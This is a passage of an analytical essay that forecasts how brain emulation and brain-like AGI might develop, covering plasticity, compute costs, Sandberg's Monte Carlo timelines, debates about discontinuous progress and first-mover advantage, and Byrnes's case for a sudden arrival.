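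Models that predict brain activity without modeling the brain's wiring may also level off, as the neural alignment of Gokce and Schrimpf's vision networks did. But those networks learned from images, and models trained directly on brain recordings may have a higher limit.

### What fixed connections leave out

Nervous systems change on several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Its synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily over fractions of a second to seconds, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Some synapses disappear and new ones form over days to weeks. Neuroscientists call these changes in synapses plasticity, and learning and long-term memory depend on them.

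Current whole-brain models cover little beyond the first of these timescales. BAAIWorm and the 2024 fly model have fixed connection weights, and Eon Systems says its virtual fly largely lacks plasticity and learning. Such a model can respond to sugar, but its response doesn't change with repeated exposure. A human emulation with fixed connections might recall the original person's childhood but be unable to remember a conversation about it an hour later.

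These models don't gain new capabilities, so forecasting their growth is trivial. Their accuracy is evidence that researchers can copy what a brain does now, but not about what the copy would learn, which the claim about predictable growth depends on.

Plasticity is hard to add to an emulation because it is hard to measure. The microscopes that can resolve a synapse require dead, preserved tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapse change over a week. They can follow neurons grown in a dish, but those receive artificial inputs and may not change as they would in a brain. The rules governing how synapses change also seem sensitive to chemistry. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, and lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests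 that moment-to-moment processing tolerates errors better than learning does.

An emulation could pass every test on the day it first runs and still develop differently from the original brain, because small errors in its learning rule can accumulate. Suppose a connection in the original brain grows by 1% with each practice session, and the emulation's rule makes it grow by 1.1%. The difference would be undetectable on the first day, but after 100 sessions the original's connection would be 2.70 times its starting strength and the emulation's 2.99 times, a gap of about 10%. Real synapses don't grow without limit, and other mechanisms may correct some errors.

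A useful test would compare learning curves as well as responses. Flies can learn to avoid an odor paired with an electric shock. Researchers could measure how quickly flies of one strain learn this and how long they remember it, then check whether an emulated fly matches both without any adjustment. A match would be the first direct evidence that an emulation's abilities grow the way the original animal's do.

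### Speed and copies

If researchers finish both jobs and run a faithful human emulation that can learn, its owners could get more work from it by running it faster or copying it, without altering its mind.

A detailed but rough estimate from 2026 is that each human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could run at up to about five times real time. Most of the chips would be needed to hold the state of the synapses in memory. The estimate puts that state at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each, so most of the 10,000 to 40,000 range depends on compressing the data.

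The need to synchronize the chips limits the simulation's speed. The simulation advances by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, and every chip must finish a step before any chip can start the next. At five times real time, each step can take no more than 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times real time, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. With 10,000 chips, each chip would handle twice as many neurons and need about 22 microseconds to update them, too long for five times real time, so an emulation can't have both the lowest cost and the highest speed.

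The next table assumes 20,000 chips per emulation and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Chips | Copies | Hours of work per hour at normal speed | Hours of work per hour at five times real time | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 | $40,000 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 10 | 50 | $400,000 |
| 2 million | 100 | 100 | 500 | $4 million |

The amount of work emulations can do grows in proportion to the hardware, so it is about as easy to forecast as anything in AI. If each emulation needed 40,000 chips, the number of copies would halve, but growth would still be proportional. The results of that work are less certain. Suppose a project takes one emulation 1,000 hours, and a tenth of it has to be done in sequence. With 100 copies, that tenth still takes 100 hours and the rest takes 9, so a hundredfold increase in hardware makes the project about nine times faster.

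Copies also start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. If the original can't follow a proof, a hundred copies probably can't either. They could study different subjects and then work together, but no one has experience with organizations whose members all began as one person. Such a group might coordinate unusually well, or all its members might make the same mistake.

An emulation running faster than real time would follow the individual practice curves described earlier, with the time axis compressed. If the original person would have needed five years to learn a profession, an emulation at five times real time could do it in one. This applies to reading and thinking, but not to laboratory experiments or conversations with ordinary people, which would seem very slow to the emulation.

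An emulation that runs faster than real time will eventually accumulate more experience than any human has, even if nobody alters it. A copy of a 40-year-old that ran at five times real time for 20 years would have 140 years of memories. No one knows how a healthy human brain would store that much, or whether its interests and judgment would stay stable.

### Modified emulations

The cost gives owners a reason to alter their emulations. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, an hour of its work costs between $8,000 and $40,000 depending on its speed, while an hour of a senior professional's work costs about $200. Developers could save money through distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. Imitating its next few seconds of behavior might be fairly cheap. Imitating how its beliefs and memories change over years would be much harder, because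 the developers would first need years of the emulation's experience to train on. Like other trained AI networks, the distilled network might also behave in unfamiliar ways in situations that its training data did not cover.

Other changes would aim to make the emulation more capable, such as adding neurons, removing the need for sleep or making connections strengthen faster. Bostrom's doubt about altered minds applies to changes like these. For example, doubling the rate at which connections change might make the emulation learn twice as fast, but it might also make new memories overwrite old ones or turn a passing worry into a lasting fear. Studies of drugs and genetic variants that alter human learning offer some guidance for small changes. Nobody has lived with a doubled learning rate throughout the brain, so predicting its effects requires extrapolation.

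Each further change adds to the uncertainty. Suppose every modification leaves 90% of the predictions based on human norms correct, and the failures are independent. About 59% of the predictions would still hold after five modifications, and 35% after ten. The real figures could be better or worse, because modifications can interact. Ten modifications form 45 pairs, and testing each modification alone would not show how any pair interacts.

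Unlike psychologists, builders could save an emulation's state, alter one copy, leave another alone and give both the same experiences. They could also raise the connections' learning rate by 1%, 2% and 5% in separate copies, fit a curve to the results and forecast the effect of a 10% increase. With enough trials, the forecast would rest on data from emulations instead of human norms. Developers already use this method for conventional AI, and it would carry the same risk that the trend might not hold beyond the tested range.

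The trials would be far more expensive, though. Giving one copy a month of experience would cost about $29 million at normal speed and $5.8 million at five times that speed. Running 256 trials at the higher speed, the number Lourie and colleagues needed for each size of small transformer, would cost about $1.5 billion. Builders also couldn't save money by starting with smaller versions, as transformer developers do. Each trial might also harm a copy that has a person's memories and feelings, which is a strong reason to run fewer trials.

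## Forecasting how suddenly brain-based AI would arrive

Nobody can run experiments on emulations until the first one exists, so forecasters also want to know when it will arrive and how much warning people will have. The same questions apply to Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which would use the brain's learning algorithms without copying a particular brain. Forecasters rely mostly on judgment in both cases, because they have no series of smaller systems to extrapolate from.

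### The technology that comes last

An early and detailed forecast for brain emulation came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulating a human brain requires enough affordable computing power, a machine that can scan a whole brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. In his model, emulation becomes possible in the year the last of these arrives.

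Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times, drawing the unknown quantities at random each time. The necessary level of detail varied around a fairly fine simulation of each neuron's electrical behavior, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. The price of computing followed S-shaped curves fitted to historical data, so progress eventually levelled off. In the model, serious work on scanning began within 30 years and took roughly a decade. Neuroscience work started at the same time, but its duration varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody can tell how hard the problem is before making a good deal of progress on it.

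Among the runs that produced an emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the 2064 figure but credits it to a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, so its figure shouldn't count as a separate estimate.

How much warning we get depends on which technology comes last. If it is hardware, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals already, and anyone following the field will see that a human emulation needs only cheaper chips. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, when few people are still paying attention. If it is scanning, developers might make many copies of the first few brains they scan.

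Sandberg repeated the exercise with a second set of historical computing prices.

| | Main dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Runs in which hardware never became good enough | 20% | 51% |

The chance that neuroscience comes last, which leaves the least warning, rises from about a third to a half between the two forecasts. Comparing only the medians would hide this difference, because they are just five years apart.

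Much of the difference arises because the percentages leave out runs in which emulation never succeeds. With the second dataset, hardware blocks emulation forever in 51% of runs but comes last in only 32%, so the 32% must refer only to successful runs. If the first dataset's percentages work the same way, hardware either blocks emulation or comes last in 65% of all runs with the first dataset and 67% with the second. Neuroscience comes last in 28% and 25% of all runs. The datasets therefore differ mainly in how often expensive hardware rules out emulation altogether, and less in how often a surprise in neuroscience brings it about.

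The choice of curve can matter far more for the date. When Sandberg fitted a plain exponential curve, the median moved to 2115 and hardware generally came last. This curve has no ceiling, but it gave a later date because it followed the long-run average and missed the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg cautions that the model mostly combines his own guesses, which seems right. It is more useful for seeing how the warning time depends on the assumptions than for picking a year.

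### If computing power is no longer the bottleneck

Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude that brain models lack data above all. Where hardware does limit simulations of mammal brains, the constraints are memory and the connections between chips rather than raw processing speed. They describe a simulation by researchers in China that used about 14,000 graphics chips to run as many simplified neurons as there are neurons in a human brain. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Because its wiring was estimated statistically from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells, it was a test of the computers rather than an emulation.

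In the companion piece *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons, who led the report, puts the first mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s, given generous funding and no major setbacks. A more cautious estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives "a few decades", but one of the report's authors works at the institute, so this estimate is hardly independent.

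These dates overlap with Sandberg's, but the reasons behind them differ. When emulation arrives late in Sandberg's main results, it is mostly because the hardware isn't ready sooner. Schons expects demand from AI companies to improve hardware anyway, and thinks emulation is limited by data and methods. If Schons is right, 2064 could still be a reasonable guess, but there would be no long, visible wait for cheaper chips.

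Suppose scanning is ready in 2040, neuroscience in 2050 and hardware in 2070. For the 20 years before human emulation arrives, researchers would know how to emulate a brain and could demonstrate it on mice, but couldn't afford the hardware to emulate a human. If the hardware were ready in 2030 instead, human emulation would become possible in 2050, as soon as the neuroscience was ready, and most of that warning would be lost.

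In Sandberg's runs where hardware wasn't the last requirement to be met, neuroscience came last about four times as often as scanning with the main dataset and three times as often with the second. If the other runs split the same way once hardware is plentiful, neuroscience would come last in roughly 75% to 81% of all runs.

If the breakthrough came late, there would also be a larger hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when the method first works. Sandberg measured this as the number of emulations $1 million would buy when they first arrived. Emulations start to compete with human workers at a value of roughly 1. In runs where hardware was the last requirement met, the value was always between 0.001 and 1. When another requirement came last, the value was typically below 1,000 but reached the billions in extreme runs.

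Current figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 graphics chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, which is already within Sandberg's budget range. The table assumes that the price of computing halves every two years. The last column shows the result if each neuron needs 100 times more computation, which is roughly the figure *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives for simulating a neuron's branches separately.

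| Year of arrival | Emulations per $1 million, simple neurons | Emulations per $1 million, detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| 2048 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 2068 | 3,500 | 35 |

On Schons's optimistic date, emulations would be either barely affordable or still very expensive, so their numbers would grow fairly gradually. Twenty years later, the first working emulation could have thousands of copies almost at once. Slower neuroscience would give people more time to prepare but could make the arrival itself more abrupt. (Computing prices may of course stop halving well before 2068.)

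Scanning should still give some warning, because it is a large physical undertaking. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The memo estimates that if superhuman AI were already doing the research, learning the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning a person another 2 to 4. Done in sequence, these steps would take 7 to 20 months, because cells need time to grow and chemicals need time to soak into tissue.

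Neuroscience might become easier to forecast. Schons doesn't expect anyone to record the activity of a whole mouse brain in the coming decades, and proposes training software to predict neurons' activity from a detailed map of their structure. Researchers would record activity in small pieces of many brains, map the same pieces, and train the software on the paired data. Nobody knows how much data this would take. If accuracy improved steadily with more data, researchers could extrapolate it much as language-model developers extrapolate loss. If the method failed until someone measured a particular molecule missing from the maps, accuracy could improve suddenly.

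### Copying a finished technology

In *Discontinuous paths*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, gave a more general reason to expect a jump. Technology usually improves in small steps because inventors have to work out each improvement. Grace argued that emulation may be an exception because its developers would be "stealing" a finished technology. Similarly, if an advanced civilization kept its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby, people outside could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any of it, then get all of it when they opened the door.

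Grace was unsure how far to trust this. Many people also expect a jump from AI designed from scratch, for different reasons, and it would be a strange coincidence if both routes were exceptions to the usual pattern of steady progress. Grace wondered whether both exceptions had a common cause, or whether steady progress is less universal than it seems.

One objection is that partial progress toward emulation would already be useful. Researchers who understood part of how the brain works could put that part into other AI long before they could emulate a person. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, where he worried that work on emulation would produce neuromorphic AI first. Emulation would then add less when it arrived, because capable brain-inspired systems would already exist. But neuromorphic AI could be the one to arrive suddenly instead, and it would lack emulation's main advantage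 for forecasters, which is its close resemblance to a known person.

Brain emulation has intermediate stages. A faithful emulation of a fly's brain would come before one of a mouse's, and a mouse's before a human's. How much warning these stages give depends on what people measure. Neuroscientists would see each success, but an economist who tracked the value of work done by emulations would see almost nothing until they approached human ability, because a mouse emulation could do little that employers would pay for.

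A third possibility is that AI designed from scratch arrives first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says emulation is unlikely to come before AGI. If so, the first emulation would be more expensive than the many AI workers already available, and its arrival would hardly change what machines could do, however sudden the scientific breakthrough was.

Past technologies offer some evidence on how often such jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looks for single advances that matched more than about ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. The group had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases. It considers such jumps rare and finds none of the usual arguments for one near AGI convincing, though it calls the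 question open. The search was incomplete, and the frequency of jumps can't be calculated without a count of all the technologies examined.

The count also excludes measures that start at zero, such as the number of human emulations in the world, because the first unit is an infinite jump by that standard. A fair test of emulation needs a broader measure, such as the cost of an hour of skilled mental work. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would not improve on a professional who charges $200. If its cost then halved every two years, it would take about 15 years to reach $200. If emulation first worked after those 15 years of falling costs, it would match the professional's price as soon as developers could make copies.

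AI Impacts also rejects the argument that easy copying causes jumps. All software is easy to copy, but a new program usually replaces millions of copies of a slightly worse one, so copying amplifies an existing jump rather than creating one. Copying could matter for emulation, because there might be no slightly worse version in wide use. That depends on whether other AI that is nearly as capable is already widely used.

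### How much of a lead the first project would have

If emulation arrived suddenly, one project might gain a large advantage. The economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, disagreed about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected emulation to transform the economy very quickly, but thought that many groups would be racing and that the winner was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that the winner could copy its best researchers and run them at high speed, so it might get a great deal of research done even with a short lead.

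If the leading project is one year ahead and runs 100 copies of its best researcher at five times normal speed, it gets 500 years of work done before its rivals have their first emulation. At $40,000 an hour for each copy, this would cost about $35 billion, which few projects could afford. If hardware had become a thousand times cheaper by then, it would cost $35 million. Hanson's view therefore looks stronger if hardware is the last piece to arrive, and Shulman's looks stronger if neuroscience is. A 2010 paper by Shulman and Sandberg discusses a similar situation, in which software is the last piece of human-level AI to arrive.

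Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's main opponent in the debate, put more weight on AI that improves its own design. His argument doesn't depend on emulation, but it could apply to a modified emulation. An emulation that could do neuroscience might find ways to improve its own model, and human experience would be a poor guide to the result.

### Byrnes's case for sudden brain-like AGI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would go from obscurity to far beyond human ability in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that brain-inspired AI would be more predictable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

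1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated.
2. One brain design, without modification, has learned to farm, do science and build rockets. A machine with the same algorithm could also learn almost anything.
3. Language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what people already know.
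4. A brain-like system would have to work out its understanding for itself. Researchers would do most of the hard work before it could do anything impressive, and little would remain after that.

Byrnes compares the last step to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little extra work.

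Two of Byrnes's guesses make the forecast especially abrupt. He guesses that training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². That is only 20 times as much as the 1-billion-parameter HRM-Text model used, and tens of thousands of groups could afford it. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superhuman ability would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, without investors, customers or a large data center that would reveal their work.

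Byrnes also expects a "neuroscience overhang", meaning that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they could search some 100,000 existing papers for the details of any trick they still needed. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks the jump wouldn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time a system could do excellent AI research, it would be good at nearly everything else too.

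All of this starts when someone finds the algorithm, which Byrnes estimates, with little confidence, will happen in 5 to 25 years. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that people could have made much earlier.

### Reasons to expect more warning

Several replies to Byrnes's post dispute that little work remains. One commenter expects researchers to find an inefficient version of the algorithm first. It might need a thousand times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, so it would first work in a large data center. It could automate much of AI research there more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a single gaming chip. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, so its abilities would add to an existing trend.

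The same commenter questions the comparison with AlphaZero. The program seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing ability for each tenfold increase in compute. The commenter places a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, and estimates that going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For future AI near the level of the best humans, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. A project that started with ten chips would need about 400,000 to finish in the same time, which outsiders would notice.

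Byrnes doubts that early versions would be useful, because a learner that understands things for itself has no need to imitate text, and imitation might even hold it back. AI developers already use most of the brain's other known techniques, such as learning from reward, so Byrnes sees little that they could usefully borrow in pieces. He may be right, but SymbolicLight and HRM-Text both combined brain-inspired parts with conventional ones and got working language models. It would be surprising if a much better learning algorithm offered nothing to combine with conventional AI.

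Another reply is that evolution works by small changes, so if the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, and engineers who copied some of them should see some benefit. A counterargument is that engineers needn't copy the innovations in the order they evolved. Inventors reached the modern steam engine through simpler engines that all worked, but someone who copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

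The brain's algorithm may not be simple, either. The first commenter considers the brain much more complex than a language model. Even an algorithm with a short description can take a long time to find and refine. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing such models took years of research. AI Impacts responds to the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm by pointing out that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps.

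The last objection is that most progress comes from scale. One commenter infers this from RWKV, Mamba and several other designs that match transformers without clearly beating them. The spiking study fits this pattern, since its spiking model scaled much like the others and had a higher loss. But all these networks learn by backpropagation from large amounts of text, whereas Byrnes is predicting a different way of learning. Their similar results are good evidence that changing the architecture makes little difference, but weaker evidence about replacing the learning algorithm, which researchers have tested much less at large scale.

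On balance, the replies suggest that a long period of visible progress is more likely than Byrnes allows, mainly because first versions are usually inefficient. A sudden jump in capability is still possible, since nobody has the algorithm and both sides are guessing how its early versions would perform.

### Whether language models have stalled

Byrnes's forecast depends on language models never reaching superhuman general ability, however much developers improve them. If they did, brain-like AGI would arrive in a world that already had something comparable, and the jump would be much smaller. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that people would find out "quite soon" whether they will.

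Language models haven't stalled so far. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. In the same month, a language model helped solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Byrnes had used the conjecture as an example when asked why nobody had found a better kind of AI if one existed. It had stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize, perhaps because the proof was hard to find rather than complicated.

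On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

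The proof is evidence against the idea that language models can't exceed human knowledge. Mathematicians had tried and failed to find one for more than 160 years, so the model can't have been repeating a proof it had read. The result also suggests that language models are more than the ordinary research tools Byrnes expected them to remain.

But Byrnes used the hypothesis as an analogy for how long an important idea can stay hidden, not to predict that a language model would fail to prove it. The analogy still holds, because a famous problem went unsolved for generations and was then solved, and Byrnes expects the same to happen with the brain's algorithm. The length of the first version of the proof doesn't show that the answer was complicated, since the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a version with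 only 76,000 lines.

Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, because a computer can check each of a model's steps. Byrnes's test of general intelligence is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Nothing checks the steps of such a project, and success may take years to show. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The models METR tested did worse on tasks that call for judgment, so Byrnes may still be right about open-ended work. The premise looks considerably weaker than it did in 2025, but a result in mathematics can't refute it.

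Stronger language models could make the arrival of brain-like AGI less abrupt, because they would narrow the gap between existing AI and the new kind and might help people evaluate it. They could also make the arrival more abrupt by doing the remaining research. If 1,000 AI agents each worked as well as one human researcher, and the work divided evenly among them, they would finish 30 person-years of research in 11 days.

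### Signs to watch for

The first four rows of this table concern emulation, and the rest concern brain-like AGI.

| What to watch | Favors gradual arrival | Favors sudden arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Animal emulations | Faithful flies, then mice, pass independent tests years before anyone attempts a human | Small animals resist for decades, then one method works on flies and mice within months |
| Predicting neurons' activity from brain structure | Accuracy rises steadily as researchers collect more data | Accuracy stays low until researchers measure one more kind of molecule |
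| Cost of computing | A human-scale simulation still costs hundreds of millions of dollars when mouse emulation works | $1 million already buys many human-scale simulations |
| Human brain scans | Developers have yet to build the thousands of microscopes they need | Detailed scans are already in storage, waiting for a model that can run them |
| First results from a new learning algorithm | It needs a large data center to match existing AI | It beats much larger language models using a few chips |
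| Partial versions of the algorithm | Each added part improves the system, alone or combined with a language model | Parts do nothing useful until researchers have the full set |
| Language models | They keep improving at long, open-ended work | They level off, while a small group's brain-like system improves every few weeks |
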